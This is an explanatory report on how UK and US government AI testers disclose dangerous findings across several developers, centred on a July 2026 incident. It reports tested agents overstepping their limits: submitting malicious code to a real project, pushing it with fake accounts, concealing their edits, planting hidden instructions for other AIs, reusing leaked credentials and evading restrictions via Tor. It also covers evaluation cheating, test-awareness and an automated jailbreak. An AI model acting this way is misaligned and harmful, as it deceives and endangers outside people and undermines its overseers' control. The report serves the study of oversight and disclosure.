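# How government AI testers disclose dangerous behaviour found in several companies' models

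## Government testers, the findings they make and the people they could tell

A government evaluator is a state body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models from competing companies, often before public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Sometimes an evaluator finds the same problem in models from more than one developer. It must then decide whom to tell about this shared finding, in what order, how soon and in how much detail.

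There is no settled name for disclosing a finding that affects several companies' models. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Disclosing a shared finding counts as information sharing, if it fits either category, but it is unusual in that a government body has the information and the companies need to be told.

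### The UK institute and CAISI

The British government created the UK institute in November 2023 out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would divide up DSIT's work and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The institute's website is out of date and still lists it under DSIT. Roughly 100 people work there, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

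The institute cannot compel developers to act. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published at its launch, stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It also acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to the companies' systems. Three years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation still did not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

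The UK institute has already lost access to new models once. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. By 12 October its scientists were testing the latest generation of models. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says this followed work with the developers and the US government.

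CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI is still the more familiar name, and the one on its 2025 and early 2026 documents.

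CAISI's powers are no greater than the British institute's. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the federal government and is charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. These jobs can conflict. The mandate doesn't forbid CAISI from telling a foreign government about a flaw in an American model, but the task of guarding against foreign regulation gives it a reason to hesitate.

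The two bodies also differ in funding. The New York Times reported £360 million in government money for the UK institute and about $10 million in 2026 funding for CAISI, though the British figure may well cover several years. In August 2026 the White House finalised the voluntary framework under which American testing now runs, but had not released it when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

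### How they get at unreleased models

Government testers depend on agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the filters, refusal training and monitors that developers use to stop misuse.

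*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK institute AISI, explains the reason for this. AISI's testers want two versions of each model, a "helpful only" version that does what the user asks and the version the developer plans to release. They also want to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to give the model extra training of their own. The helpful-only version better shows what the model can do, and the release version gives evidence of whether the safeguards hold.

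Many of the most alarming results come from a version of the model that no customer will ever use. Even if a model can plan a cyberattack with its safeguards removed, a member of the public may not be able to get the same help from the product. An announcement that doesn't distinguish the tested version from the product will mislead people.

Testers also have little time to work out whether a rival developer's model has the same problem. In the scheme that AISI was piloting when it wrote *Early lessons*, the quickest automated checks took one to two weeks including the write-up, and the most thorough tests took several weeks. The institute wanted to report back to the developer before release.

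### Other state testers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Its requests for access have legal force, unlike those of the British and American bodies. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a framework for responding to AI incidents, based on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Singapore's institute is at Nanyang Technological University. Australia opened a centre in 2026, after the UK institute's chief technology officer travelled there to meet government leaders. The New York Times lists similar bodies in Canada, China, France and India. NIST announced that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published a list of key practices and open questions in the field.

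### Four kinds of finding

A weakness in a safeguard lets someone get past it. The New York Times described how four of the UK institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot declined, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This is the closest of the four kinds of finding to an ordinary software bug, because the developer can usually do something about it, and anyone who learns the method before then can use it.

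A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do when a tester pushes it. In the spring of 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. In a case like this the developer has no flaw to patch, but it can restrict access to the model or add more safeguards, and network operators can strengthen their defences if somebody tells them in time.

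A bad propensity is a tendency to do harm that nobody asked for. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in simulated replicas of a cyber test. The model frequently attacked people who had nothing to do with the task, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so this is also a shared finding. Propensities are awkward to report because they depend so much on how the tester sets up the scenario, and a developer can always object that the scenario was unrealistic.

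An incident is an event in which a test reaches people outside it. The replicas copied a real incident from July 2026. AISI (2026) reported that, during a UK institute test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests* reported that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. After an incident, the evaluator is no longer a neutral party, because its own test environment failed to contain the model. It has to disclose its own failure along with the developers'.

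### Who could be told

Six audiences have some claim to hear about a finding, and they can do quite different things with it.

- The developer concerned can fix the problem, and usually hears first. When the UK institute's red team (testers who play the attacker) took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, it followed its normal routine of sharing results with the company, which then tries a fix and reports back.
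- Other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it.
- Other agencies of the same government may have to defend against the danger, or may know things that change how serious it looks. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across the US government who regularly give feedback on its evaluations. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agencies.
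- Allied governments have citizens who use the same models. DSIT promised in 2023 that the institute would share results with countries where a model was going to be deployed, when it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".
- Third parties whom a test has harmed, or nearly harmed, such as the maintainer in July 2026, have no agreement with anyone and may not even know that an AI was involved.
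- The public, which includes independent researchers and the press, can hold both the developer and the evaluator to account. It is also the only audience that is certain to include attackers.

The UK institute publishes a good deal, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Even a published account can leave out the most useful fact. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that provided the anthrax recipe, so its readers know the weakness exists but can't tell whether they use the affected product.

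### Why several developers make it harder

An evaluator working with one developer has one set of secrets to protect and one timetable to agree. Adding a second developer more than doubles the work, because the evaluator must also prevent each company's secrets from leaking to the other.

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Evaluators see commercially sensitive material about unreleased products, and the UK institute, AISI, guards it. In *Early lessons*, AISI described using a code name for each main company, another for each pre-deployment exercise, and lists of named staff who may see material only if they need to. These precautions are sensible, but someone has to see findings from both companies to notice that they share a flaw, and acting on it means telling one company something learned from testing another's model. If AISI tells a developer that an attack also works on a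 rival's model, the developer may be able to guess whose model it is, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

The companies can't easily resolve this among themselves. DSIT noted in 2023 that competition law and intellectual property concerns can limit what firms tell each other, and suggested the institute as a "trusted intermediary". That is a reasonable idea, but it leaves the evaluator with all the responsibility for discretion.

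Developers may also need different amounts of time to fix the same problem, since one may be able to block an attack with a new filter while another has to retrain its model. If the quicker company announces its fix, it tells attackers what to try on everyone else. They have good reason to try, because the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The gaps may differ between models, but an attacker loses little by checking. The usual answer is an embargo, a period in which those who know of a finding agree not to make it public. A long embargo protects the slowest developer but leaves users relying on products with a known flaw.

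Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to decide when to disclose. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so an evaluator waiting for a fix before disclosing may find that those copies never get one. Open models also limit how long it is useful to stay silent about a capability. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a cyber capability that an evaluator keeps quiet about for half a year could be freely available by the time the evaluator discloses it.

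Government evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. A developer that thinks a rival got gentler treatment, or an earlier warning, can decline to hand over its next model, and neither the UK institute nor CAISI could compel it. I don't think this threat should be overstated, since developers benefit from the expert testing. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". But the September episode showed that access can also stop for reasons unrelated to an evaluator's conduct. It is hard to judge from outside whether this dependence has ever led evaluators to soften a disclosure, because so much of their work stays private.

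### The order of the decisions

The choices come in a rough sequence, and the early ones limit the later ones. Before any test, the evaluator and the developer agree on what is confidential and who may publish what. After a test, the evaluator judges how serious the result is and whether other companies' models behave the same way, which may require new tests on models it holds under separate agreements. Next it decides which developers to tell, whether to tell them all at the same time, and how much each may learn about the others. It then decides what to tell other governments, and after that what to tell the public and when. If a developer does nothing, the evaluator must decide whether to take the matter to ministers, a regulator or the public.

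An incident disrupts this sequence because outsiders may need a warning before anyone has worked out what went wrong. The evaluators have also sometimes lacked a procedure. After a year of testing, AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that it was still "developing our understanding" of how to disclose findings that might bear on national security to a developer.

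## From discovery to publication: the UK institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing targeted people and organisations outside the test. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. The institute published an account one week after it learned of the incident, naming two competing developers and admitting its own mistakes.

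### The test and the 19 actions

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents can practise attacks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, the post that disclosed the incident, covers 122 runs of seven models: 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5, 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 of the other five combined.

The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet against real people or organisations, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the totals don't reliably show how often either model would do this.

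In that effort, Mythos 5 treated a real open-source project (software that anyone may read and propose changes to) as a possible route to its goal. It submitted malicious code and promoted it through fake accounts. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to individuals, and left hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might read them. One agent posted public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

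The most serious attempts failed. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test and that several attempts nearly succeeded.

OpenAI (2026) described its model's two actions in a post on 4 August. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public, and it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server setup did not work, and there was no sign that any outside system had contacted it. Findings about two developers' models can be hard to keep separate. The institute could not fully explain the credential reuse to OpenAI without revealing something about a competitor's model.

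The institute made the incident possible by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests. In some runs, the institute also misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That error doesn't fully explain the incident, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went outside the test.

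### 28 July to 3 August: containment and private notices

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began checking within minutes and soon found the malicious code submission. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Over the following hours and days, it searched the remaining transcripts.

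The unauthorised activity began on 25 July and went on for up to three days because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. General network monitoring raised the alarm, and the response was then quick. The activity might have continued for longer if the agent hadn't used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosts the project.

The institute notified GitHub, and together they removed what the agent had left on the platform and notified the users it had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties. It gave no dates for these notices, but it clearly told GitHub before publishing. That order was right because agents had already used material other agents had left behind, and a public report would have sent curious people looking for whatever remained.

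The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, was an obvious body to brief early, but the date of first contact about the incident is unclear. The institute's August post directs organisations to the NCSC's guidance but doesn't mention a briefing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, credits the NCSC with supporting the security work that followed, so the agency was involved by the end of September. It probably heard about the incident in the first week, since the two bodies routinely work together.

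The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after containing the incident and one day before publishing. Part of that delay is easy to defend, because the institute first found Mythos 5's code submission and had to review many transcripts before it could be sure which other models were involved. Still, an early, incomplete warning would have been useful to OpenAI, because OpenAI knew of a similar case by then.

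On 29 July, Irregular, a private company that tests OpenAI's models for security, notified OpenAI of an incident in a separate hacking exercise. Irregular had meant to cut the exercise off from the internet and told the models that it was, but had misconfigured the environment. The name of one fictional target matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic weakness, then found credentials for the site and used them. Irregular identified no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was unfinished when OpenAI published. It paused the tests, and the owners of affected systems were notified.

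Irregular's finding also involved more than one lab, since OpenAI mentioned related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. If the institute had also contacted OpenAI on 29 July, OpenAI would have had two reports in one day of its models acting outside a test. It could then have used the next five days to ask its other testing partners to check their environments.

The institute didn't say in its August post when it told Anthropic. Anthropic had a statement out on the day of publication, so it presumably had some warning. The institute found the Mythos 5 submission on the first day and could have told Anthropic almost a week before it told OpenAI, which would have given Anthropic much longer than its competitor to prepare. If the institute instead waited until 3 August, Anthropic was unaware for six days of the incident, in which its model was responsible for 17 of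 the 19 actions. Either choice might have been reasonable, but outsiders can't assess it without the date.

In the August post, the institute did not name the other five models or say whether it had told their developers anything. They may all have been other Anthropic and OpenAI models, in which case there was no other developer to tell. But if a third company made any of them, it would have wanted to know that its model had faced the same task under the same conditions and stayed within the range, even though 44 runs across five models are too few to give much reassurance.

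### 4 August: what each party published

The institute published its post and a longer technical report on 4 August. It named both developers and both models, gave the number of actions for each, and admitted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. It left the open-source project's name out of the post, which spared the maintainer some unwanted attention.

Naming the companies was fairer than leaving them anonymous, which would have put every frontier developer under suspicion. Giving the numbers also kept readers from treating OpenAI's part in the incident as equal to Anthropic's.

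OpenAI published on the same day and referred to Anthropic only as "another lab", though it linked to the institute's post, which identified Anthropic. The wording may have been a courtesy, or a habit of not discussing competitors. The institute had stressed that nobody told the agents to keep off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI usefully added that the task prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. The agents therefore had some indication of the boundary, although they had no explicit rules for using the internet.

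OpenAI thanked the institute and promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also wanted "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". The Record reported that this incident and similar announcements by the two developers had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

In a short first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that the company added on X that it was working with the institute to find out what the model had understood.

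Later in the month, Anthropic put more weight on the test conditions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, compared the institute's incident with three that Anthropic had disclosed itself. Anthropic wrote that the models in its own cases had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, whereas in the institute's test Mythos 5 "had been deliberately given internet access". That is accurate, and the institute had said the same, but the comparison draws attention to the institute's decision and away from the model's. Anthropic didn't put all the blame on the testers. It acknowledged that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed, and it paused some external cyber tests, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported.

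The argument from permissive conditions is also weaker for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute assured readers that the models, as configured for the test, were not commercially available. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that it ships without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the version on general sale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise described the safeguards disabled for the test as those the company deploys with general-release models like Fable 5. Some invited customers may therefore have been running Mythos 5 with much the same safeguards missing. Those customers had particular reason to read the institute's August post, and its assurance about commercial availability could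 have misled them.

### August to October: the pause and the two analyses

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and searched its records for similar behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews.

On 1 October, roughly two months after the incident, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing that week. It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It described this as a first phase. Testing in simulation had continued in the meantime, and on 28 September AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

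Anthropic released its next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, in early September without first submitting it to the institute. This was the first time the company had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic was offering the model only to US organisations at the time, and the White House's reported request to withhold new models from the institute dates from the same month. These are more likely explanations than retaliation for the August disclosure, which Jones did not link to the release.

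The institute and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, then published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. Their terms for sharing let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and a larger group read versions with sensitive information removed. Other evaluators could copy this arrangement, which lets a developer examine its model's behaviour closely while limiting how many people see the details of outsiders involved in a test.

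Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's analysis, wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. During the incident, it had described the maintainer as a simulated character. They added information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the code, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

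With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", finding bad arguments for whatever would let it finish the task. Neither a simple misunderstanding nor the institute's configuration alone explains these results well.

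The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
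| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed it was on the real internet. The researchers also wrote that the problem extends across "multiple models and model providers", which in this experiment means two providers. They also cited incidents involving Meta's and Google's models, but did not test those companies' models in the same scenarios.

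Anthropic's analysis agreed that the conduct was serious, and the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two analyses differ over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

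The first explanation suits Anthropic, which sells the newer models, but Järviniemi and colleagues would not commit to it. The possibility of being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but far more often with Anthropic's later models. If suspicion of a test caused the good behaviour, those models may not behave well elsewhere. Anthropic's own simulations also gave a more worrying result than the institute's tests. eWeek reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. This doesn't contradict the institute's 0.3%, because the two sets of tests measured different things, but together the results make it hard to call the problem fixed.

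### An evaluator reporting on itself

Outsiders disagreed about who was to blame for the incident. Engadget blamed the two companies' models in its headline, while the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation". Both descriptions are fair, but the institute had an interest in readers preferring the first, because the more novel and alarming the models' behaviour seemed, the easier it was to forgive the institute for failing to prepare for it. Developers have the opposite interest, since they can more easily excuse a model's behaviour if the test was reckless.

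The institute was fairly open about its own failings, which it could have left to an appendix in a paper about deceptive agents. It conceded that in earlier years it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also admitted to the misconfigured prompts and the lack of live monitoring.

Some of the post is more self-serving. The institute said the incident occurred in "a controlled evaluation", but the test reached strangers on the internet for three days. It also wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. Yet on 21 July, a week before the alarm, AISI had published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, but it was a warning that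 these models would look for methods their testers had not intended.

Another problem is that the institute wrote the task, decided afterwards which actions had exceeded it, counted them and chose how to group them. In classifying the actions, it was also deciding how much of the blame belonged to the companies. OpenAI accepted the count but worded its account carefully, writing that the institute "considered these actions unsanctioned" and explaining why. OpenAI had one day's notice, so it could hardly have checked the classification itself.

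In August the institute announced that it intended to commission an outside review from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, although the review's scope was not yet settled. On 23 October, 80 days after the first disclosure, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the institute was still sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR. A separate METR investigation, which Anthropic announced in September, covers only Anthropic's own incidents. In that investigation, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The institute's review needs similar access to staff and internal records, because transcripts can show what the models did but not why the institute left internet access on or when it told Anthropic.

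## What testing agreements say about confidentiality and publication

The UK institute may have needed permission from Anthropic and OpenAI to name them in August 2026, or it may have had to do no more than notify them. That depended on the terms it had agreed with each company before the tests, which are not public. CAISI's testing agreements are not public either, though the American government has issued press releases about them. The British government has published three short memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are written agreements on how parties will work together, usually without legal force.

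### What the parties need to settle before a test

A test produces transcripts, scores, a written report and often a set of prompts that got past the model's safeguards. The developer supplied the model and the evaluator designed the test, so both have a claim to own these. Ownership matters most for the attack prompts, because evaluators build some of them from the developer's confidential information. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details". In 2025 its testers searched OpenAI's protections against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said the testers used their knowledge of the system's design to create attacks.

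Suppose one of those attacks also works on Anthropic's model. If the agreement with OpenAI treats everything derived from OpenAI's confidential information as confidential, the institute needs OpenAI's consent to show Anthropic the attack. It wouldn't need consent if the attack belonged to the institute. The parties could settle this in one sentence before the test. Settling it afterwards would be much harder, because OpenAI would then know that the sentence would help a competitor.

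Testing agreements also have to define what is confidential and for how long. A model's existence and release date stop being secret on launch day, but the design of its safeguards may stay sensitive for years. A definition that covers "all information about the model" would include any dangerous behaviour the evaluator found, so the evaluator would need permission to warn anyone.

Evaluators also keep some information confidential. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024), since renamed, withholds the details of its methods to prevent manipulation of the results, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. For the same reason, AISI wants "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer won't record what testers type into its model. Without those records, the developer can't look up what happened and depends on the evaluator for evidence. The evaluator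 may have to share some of its prompts before the developer can reproduce the problem.

An agreement that lets "the government" see the results is also too vague, because agencies may use them differently. A cyber defence agency would use a finding to protect networks, a regulator might use it against the company, and an intelligence agency might prefer that nobody fixed the flaw. A developer could reasonably agree to share results with the cyber defence agency but object to sharing them with the other two.

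Contractors complicate this further. By February 2024 the UK institute had partnered with 22 outside organisations, including Trail of Bits for cyberattacks and Faculty AI for safeguards. It also worked with METR and Apollo Research on demonstrations of what AI agents could do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both among its own outside testers. These are small organisations with rare skills, so it's natural that companies and governments both hire them. But one of them could learn of a flaw while working for a company and then find the same flaw while working for a government. An agreement should therefore specify which contractors may see results and whether they may use what they learned elsewhere.

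The most obvious conflict is over publication. An agreement might give a developer the right to check a draft for errors, remove trade secrets, delay the report, or stop it altogether. The first two rights are easy to justify because testers make mistakes and sometimes include more than they should. A right to delay is reasonable if it has a fixed limit and an exception for urgent danger. When a report covers several developers, even a modest right of review causes problems. Companies that see the whole draft learn about their competitors' models before the public does, but if each sees only its own part, nobody outside the evaluator can check the comparison, which is often the most newsworthy part. The report also has to wait until the longest review period ends.

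The UK institute told OpenAI about the July 2026 incident one day before publishing. Either OpenAI had no right to a longer review, or it waived that right, or the agreement didn't apply to this kind of incident.

The parties also need a procedure for disagreements, such as when the evaluator wants to publish a result that the developer believes came from an unrealistic test. They might name a senior official on each side to decide, or agree that the evaluator will print the developer's objection next to the finding. Without a procedure, each side relies on its leverage, since the developer can withhold its next model and the evaluator can go public.

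An agreement that doesn't mention confidentiality or publication doesn't leave the evaluator free to disclose. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. English courts can stop someone from disclosing information received in confidence, even where no contract exists, although a defendant can argue that disclosure was in the public interest. Lawyers could debate whether a model's dangerous behaviour is a trade secret, so an evaluator would be better off settling that question before it has an urgent warning to send.

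### The American agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The parties would also do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. NIST didn't define a major new model, so it is unclear whether an update to an older model would count.

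The announcement's only commitment about sharing findings was that the American institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart. British officials could therefore expect to see at least some of the results on unreleased American models. NIST didn't say whether either company could learn anything from the tests on the other's models.

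An early case shows that the arrangement allowed publication, at least when the company cooperated. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. They first shared their findings with OpenAI, according to NIST, and then published an overview and a more detailed technical report.

OpenAI also publishes some of these findings. It told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it reports outside testers' results in its system cards, the documents it issues alongside new models, "where possible and relevant". This leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. A system card is also a poor place to disclose a weakness found in several companies' models, since a company has no reason to discuss its competitors' weaknesses there and probably doesn't know about them.

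CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements. When NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it said CAISI had revised its existing partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST didn't name the companies in those partnerships, but a spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Nobody has explained publicly which clauses changed.

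The two announcements differ in ways that may reflect the new terms. The 2024 announcement featured the UK institute prominently, but the 2026 one doesn't mention it. CAISI may still share results with the institute, but the announcement no longer commits it to doing so. The newer agreements are meant to support "information-sharing" that leads to voluntary product improvements, and to inform the government about AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". If a model turned out to be unusually good at hacking, CAISI would therefore tell its developer about a risk to manage, and might also tell other officials that the model gives America an advantage.

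NIST said in its announcement that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests as well as advise through the TRAINS Taskforce. A developer that signs an agreement therefore accepts that a wide range of officials could be involved, but NIST didn't say there whether the developer may exclude any of them.

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. This could help CAISI compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which it could never do on an ordinary network, but it could also make disclosure much slower. If officials classify a result, CAISI can give the details only to people with security clearance, and a developer's safety team may have few of them. To warn five developers, CAISI would need either cleared staff at all five or a version of the warning with the classified parts removed. The redacted version is quicker, but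 it may omit what an engineer needs to fix the problem.

NIST wrote that the parties had drafted the agreements with the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Flexibility is sensible in a field that changes this fast, but it may leave hard decisions about disclosure until the developer already knows what the finding is and has a stake in the decision.

CAISI has agreements with five developers, so it is well placed to notice when several models share a flaw. It can warn all five together only if the agreements have compatible terms. If four companies let CAISI describe a finding to competitors without naming the source and the fifth does not, CAISI must either leave out the fifth company's results or ask its permission, which would reveal that another company's model has a problem.

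### The missing announcement

The May 2026 announcement soon went offline. On 11 May its link led to a message that the page could not be found, and later to CAISI's general website, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that officials had told CAISI staff to take the page down without telling them why. A copy saved on the day of release preserves the wording.

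The government withdrew the announcement within a week. Because the contracts are unpublished, the announcement had been the main public evidence of what three large companies had agreed to. Withdrawing it didn't necessarily change the agreements.

The Next Web placed the removal in a wider dispute about who in Washington should oversee AI. On 21 May President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and created reporting requirements, saying he was worried it might weaken America's lead. He signed a different order on 2 June. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed to two senior White House officials on 26 June, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings altogether. If those reports were accurate, the publication clauses in CAISI's agreements mattered less than they seemed to, because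 a more senior official could block a report even if the developer had consented and CAISI wanted to publish it.

The White House's voluntary testing framework is also unpublished, although Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) requested its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) noted that the letter's signatories came from both left and right.

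A later agreement with the White House is more public but covers a different subject. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Better internal controls might help a company act on a warning, but they don't determine whether a government tester may send the same warning to that company's competitors.

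### The British memoranda

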